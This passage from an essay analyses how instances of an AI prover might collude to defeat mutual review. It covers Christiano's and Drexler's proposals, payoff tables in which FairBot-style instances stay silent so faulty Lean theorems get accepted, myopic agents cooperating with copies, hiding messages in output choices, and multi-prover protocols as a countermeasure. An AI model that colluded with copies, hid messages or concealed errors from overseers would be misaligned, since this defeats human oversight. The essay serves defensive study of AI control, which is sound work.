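In the discussion under Christiano's post, Yudkowsky objected that the instances could coordinate without any contact. Each could predict that the others were in the same situation and settle on a focal point. The commenter jimrandomh replied that the instances were not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each cares first about its own release, which it certainly loses if it withholds a proof. Each is therefore worse off if all withhold than if all answer, so they have nothing to gain by coordinating. But jimrandomh doubted that a real AI would have such convenient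 preferences. It might, for example, expect to undo its punishment after taking over.

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, asked why overseers with so much control over the AI couldn't ask it for the shortest proof it could find. Christiano answered that the overseers can reward an instance for producing a proof, because the filter can check it, but they can't tell whether the instance is lying when it says it found no shorter one.

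Christiano later gave up the scheme, adding a note to his post that it "doesn't work at all." In an earlier note, he had admitted that his argument required a proof of what a rational agent would do, and that nobody knew how to give one. For instance, an AI might withhold a proof because it suspected that it was only a simulation.

The objections all depend on the instances having preferences about what the overseers receive. A prover like AlphaProof may not have such preferences, since its training rewards it only for finding short proofs. With such a prover, Christiano's questions could still effectively remove arbitrary choices from the output, although they would require a lot of resources.

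### Drexler's case that collusion is avoidable

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people have dismissed useful safety plans because they assume that highly capable AIs would inevitably collude. To refute that assumption, he only needs to show that some useful arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails to prevent it doesn't refute his argument.

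In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier. The table applies them to two instances of one prover that review each other's work.

| Condition that helps collusion | Two instances reviewing each other |
|---|---|
| Few participants | Yes, only two |
| Collusion works even if some participants defect | Partly, since each piece of work has only one reviewer |
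| Similar participants | Yes, the weights are the same |
| Free communication | No, if the overseers keep them apart |
| Repeated decisions with visible actions | No, if they meet once and never see the results |
| Everyone knows all of this | Possibly, if their instructions describe the arrangement |

Drexler would rather use many different systems with few communication channels between them, and have some look for faults in the others' answers. He accepts that copies of a system give identical answers to identical inputs, and says that designers must treat the copies as a single source of information for some purposes.

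Adding reviewers helps much less if they are alike. Suppose each of 20 reviewers has a 10% chance of reporting a certain error. The chance that at least one reports it is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰) if their decisions are independent, but only 10% if they always make the same decision.

Yudkowsky replied to Drexler that 20 AIs much smarter than people would find a way to get the better outcome for themselves. He granted that two AIs with exactly opposite goals might have a reason to betray each other, but said creating such a pair would take far more control over an AI's goals than current methods give. He would rather build a single AI that thinks only about one technical problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to think about minds. AIs meant to expose each other's deceptions have to think about other minds and deception. He expected both plans to fail, but the one with several AIs to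 fail more easily.

This is awkward for anyone who wants to confine a prover to mathematics and also have its instances police each other. An instance can ignore the other one if it only has to find errors in a proof, but not if it has to judge whether the other is hiding something.

Neither Drexler nor Yudkowsky has a theorem that settles their disagreement, and the results about FairBot partly support both. Adding participants doesn't by itself prevent Löbian cooperation, since three FairBots cooperate just as two do. But if a program that always defects replaces one of the three, the other two defect as well, so a single dependable reporter is enough to prevent cooperation. For mathematical work, Drexler's argument is stronger, because the tasks are narrow and a reviewer can often support its report with evidence a computer can check.

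### Two instances that review each other's proofs

Suppose two instances each translate a theorem into Lean and prove it. Both proofs pass Lean's check, but each formal statement is weaker than the original theorem. The instances then review each other's work, and each notices the other's error. An instance gets 2 points if the other doesn't report its work, and 1 point for reporting the other's. Each pair below gives instance 1's points, then instance 2's.

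| | Instance 2 stays silent | Instance 2 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 stays silent | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |
| Instance 1 reports | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before. Staying silent counts as cooperating and reporting as defecting, so an instance that only compares its options will report.

Now suppose each instance follows FairBot(k)'s rule, staying silent if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the other will stay silent, and reporting otherwise. If k is large enough, both stay silent and get 2 points each, and the overseers receive two faulty theorems with clean reviews.

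The overseers could instead give each instance its old score minus the other's:

| | Instance 2 stays silent | Instance 2 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 stays silent | (0, 0) | (−3, 3) |
| Instance 1 reports | (3, −3) | (0, 0) |

The game is now zero-sum, meaning that the two instances' scores always add up to zero, so no outcome is better for both than mutual reporting.

Under zero-sum rewards, two instances that follow FairBot(k)'s rule still stay silent, because the proof that they do so doesn't use the payoffs. But the rewards affect whether training would favour that rule. Under the original rewards, instances that follow it get 2 points when they meet each other, while instances that always report get 1 point against either kind of instance. Under zero-sum rewards, all these matches end in 0, so training would favour neither rule. To favour reporting, the overseers could deduct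 points from a reviewer whenever someone later finds an error that it passed.

Raising the reward for a report can give instances a reason to make errors. If the reward were 3 points instead of 1, two instances that reported each other would earn 3 points each, while two that stayed silent would earn only 2. But two instances that did faultless work would also earn only 2 each, so both would gain by making errors for the other to report. Zero-sum rewards avoid this because the instances can't both profit from the errors.

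Zero-sum rewards prevent two AIs from both gaining only in what the overseers score. Yudkowsky's designer and checker hope to share the universe. If they cared about that more than their scores, no scoring rule for reviews would make them opponents.

### Systems that care only about the present task

Hubinger hoped that any goals a STEM AI developed would be myopic. *Open Problems with Myopia*, by Mark Xu and Hubinger, explains why even a myopic instance may have reason to make deals with other instances.

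Their example is an agent that can press a button in each of a series of episodes. Pressing it earns 1 point in the current episode and takes 10 points from the agent in the next. A myopic agent, which cares only about the current episode, should press it, since the loss falls on the next agent. But if it knows that the agent in the previous episode reasons exactly as it does, it can infer that they both make the same choice. Its score is then 1 − 10 = −9 if it presses and 0 if it refrains. Refraining is 9 points better in the current episode, so the myopic agent refrains, in effect cooperating with its copies.

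Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory", a way of making decisions that rules out unintended coordination. An agent with such a theory would always defect against copies of itself, and would never turn itself into another kind of agent or build one. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, meets the first requirement but not the second, because an agent that follows it can expect to do better by changing how it decides. One commenter found it worrying to depend on keeping AIs dumb in some ways while they surpass people in others.

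Training may already discourage collusion. Another comment under the post argues that policy-gradient training, a common kind of reinforcement learning, teaches reward-seeking agents to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma, provided that their training includes similar situations. This method reinforces each action according to the reward that followed, and reporting earns more whatever the other instance does. The commenter expects more collusion if developers select among whole networks instead. In the review game, a network scores 2 if its copies stay silent when they meet and 1 if they report, so such selection would favour silence.

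Xu and Hubinger also describe two myopic players whose actions are swapped half the time, so that each is rewarded for what the other tried to do. Each player's expected payoff is then the average of the two. Applied to the original review game, this gives both instances the following score:

| | Instance 2 stays silent | Instance 2 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 stays silent | 2 | 1.5 |
| Instance 1 reports | 1.5 | 1 |

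Each instance now does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so neither has to predict the other or consider the future. Overseers could produce the same table without any swapping by training one network on the average score of its copies, so they should score each instance separately.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues explain how LawZero would keep its Scientist AI from having a stake in any outcome. The system learns to assign accurate probabilities to statements, and its developers never train it on the effects its predictions have when it is in use. If this works, two such predictors would have no reason to protect each other, though they could still make the same mistakes.

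### Simpler reasons for two copies to stay silent

Shared mistakes are a much more likely cause of joint silence than Löb's theorem, because two copies of a prover can overlook the same error without proving anything about each other. Löbian cooperation would require a rule for acting on such proofs, which current provers lack, and the proofs would be far too long unless somebody found a shortcut.

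The simplest case is two copies that review the same proof with the same instructions and no randomness. Their verdicts match, so the second review adds no information.

If the model's reviews vary randomly, the second review helps a little. Suppose that out of 100 errors, 15 are of a kind that the model never notices. Each copy also misses 5 of the other 85 by chance, so it misses 20 in all. The probability that both copies miss any given one of those 85 is (5/85)², so on average they both miss about 0.3 of the 85. Together, the two copies miss about 15.3 of the 100 errors, while two unrelated reviewers that each missed 20% would together miss only 4.

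Copies can also share mistakes when they review each other's work. An instance that misunderstands a definition when it writes a formal statement will probably not notice the same misunderstanding in a copy's statement. The experiments on language models are consistent with this, since copies often agreed even when the instructions rewarded them for differing.

Overseers could test which explanation is right by giving an instance work with a known error, along with the code of a simple partner program that always reports. An instance that follows FairBot's rule can't prove that this partner will stay silent, so it reports the error, while an instance that has overlooked the error stays silent as before. If an instance's reports depended on its partner, that would be a serious warning, even if no formal proof were involved.

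Löb's theorem would matter more if overseers had already dealt with the simpler causes of coordination. It is the only route by which instances could still coordinate if they had different code, different inputs and no way to exchange messages.

### Withholding code and varying the instances

Duclaux and colleagues suggest treating what agents can learn about each other as a design choice. In their simulations, programs cooperated only above certain levels of transparency. An instance following FairBot's rule can't prove anything useful about a partner whose code it has never seen, so it reports.

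This works only because FairBot defects by default. Two instances that follow CupodBot's rule would report each other if they had each other's code, but would stay silent if the overseers withheld it. Overseers therefore need to make reporting the default before they hide any code.

Code can also be hard to hide from a copy. An instance already has most of its partner's code if it can read its own weights and has information that its partner's are the same. Publishing the weights would let it read them even without access to its own. Withholding code also does not prevent shared mistakes, because two copies can miss the same error even if neither has any information about the other.

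Overseers can reduce shared mistakes by using provers from different developers, trained on different data. This also prevents cooperation that depends on exact copies, such as CliqueBot's. Löbian cooperation would still be possible in principle, but the necessary proofs would probably be harder to find. For present provers, variety is more useful than secrecy because shared mistakes are the more pressing problem.

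### Leaving no free choice in the output

A prover can use its output to send a message only if it has several acceptable outputs to choose from. Overseers can remove much of that choice by having an ordinary program rename the variables, standardize the layout and delete unnecessary steps. Christiano's questions would go further by allowing only one possible proof each.

Another option is to use the prover only to guide a search whose result doesn't depend on the guidance. For example, a program might have to find the shortest of many routes and prove that no other is shorter. Good guidance helps it choose which routes to try first and which large groups to rule out early. Bad guidance slows the program down, but if there is only one shortest route, the program still finds it. The prover can then influence only how long the search takes, and overseers can hide that by releasing every result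 at a fixed time.

A reviewer needs at least one choice, though, because the overseers want to know whether it found an error. The overseers can require a formal proof that a statement has some property they care about, such as agreeing with a second, independently written version, rather than accepting the statement whenever the reviewer has no objection. A reviewer that stays silent then blocks the statement.

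People may also be able to do more of the reviewing themselves. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky's list, Christiano argues that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. If so, overseers can often check a report, or a sample of the unreported work, even when they could not have done the work themselves. This is less true of translations into Lean, because the reviewer has to understand both versions of the theorem.

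### Multi-prover interactive proofs

In 1988, Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson introduced multi-prover interactive proofs, a method for questioning provers that might be colluding. A verifier with limited computing power questions two or more provers with unlimited computing power. The provers can agree on any strategy beforehand, but they can't communicate once the questions begin. A good protocol makes the verifier likely to reject a false claim whatever strategy the provers agreed on.

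Here is a simple protocol. The overseers have a list of m conditions, each about three variables that can be true or false. One condition might be "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The provers claim to know values for the variables that satisfy all the conditions at once. The overseers do the following:

1. They put the provers on separate machines and pick one condition at random.
2. They ask prover 1 for the values of the three variables in that condition.
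3. They pick one of those three variables at random and ask prover 2 for its value.
4. They accept if prover 1's values satisfy the condition and the two provers agree on the variable they were both asked about.

If the claim is true, honest provers always pass. Suppose it is false. Prover 2 sees only the name of a variable, so its strategy is a list with one value for each variable. If it answers at random, it picks one of these lists at random. Every list violates at least one condition, and the overseers pick a violated condition with probability at least 1/m. Prover 1 must then either give values that violate the condition, and fail at once, or differ from prover 2's list on at least one of the condition's three variables. The overseers ask prover 2 about that variable with probability at least 1/3. They therefore catch the provers with probability at least 1/(3m) in each round.

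With 1,000 conditions, the chance of catching the provers in one round is only 1 in 3,000. But the overseers can repeat the questions with new random choices, and after 30,000 rounds the chance that the provers have never been caught is less than 1 in 20,000.

The calculation doesn't depend on how the provers arrived at their strategy. They may be exact copies, they may have agreed on a focal point, or each may have used Löb's theorem to work out what the other would do. In every case, each prover's answer can depend only on its own questions and on what it knew beforehand. The guarantee therefore covers Löbian coordination even if nobody detects it.

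The overseers can express the claim that a statement has a proof of at most n characters as a list of conditions like these. This is useful when the proof is too long for a computer to read in full, as an ordinary proof is not. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund showed around 1990 that a verifier can use two provers to check claims whose written proofs would be exponentially long.

The guarantee fails if the provers can communicate during the questioning or predict the random choices. It also doesn't control which of several true claims they prove, or which of several valid solutions they use, so they may still be able to hide a message in their answers. The provers can also refuse to answer, which can keep the overseers from learning that a claim is true but can't make them accept a false one.

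In the review game, by contrast, two silent instances get two faulty theorems accepted. A multi-prover protocol could replace that arrangement only if the overseers could state formally what they want to check. Here they want to check whether each translation is faithful, and stating that as a list of exact conditions would require first translating the theorem correctly.
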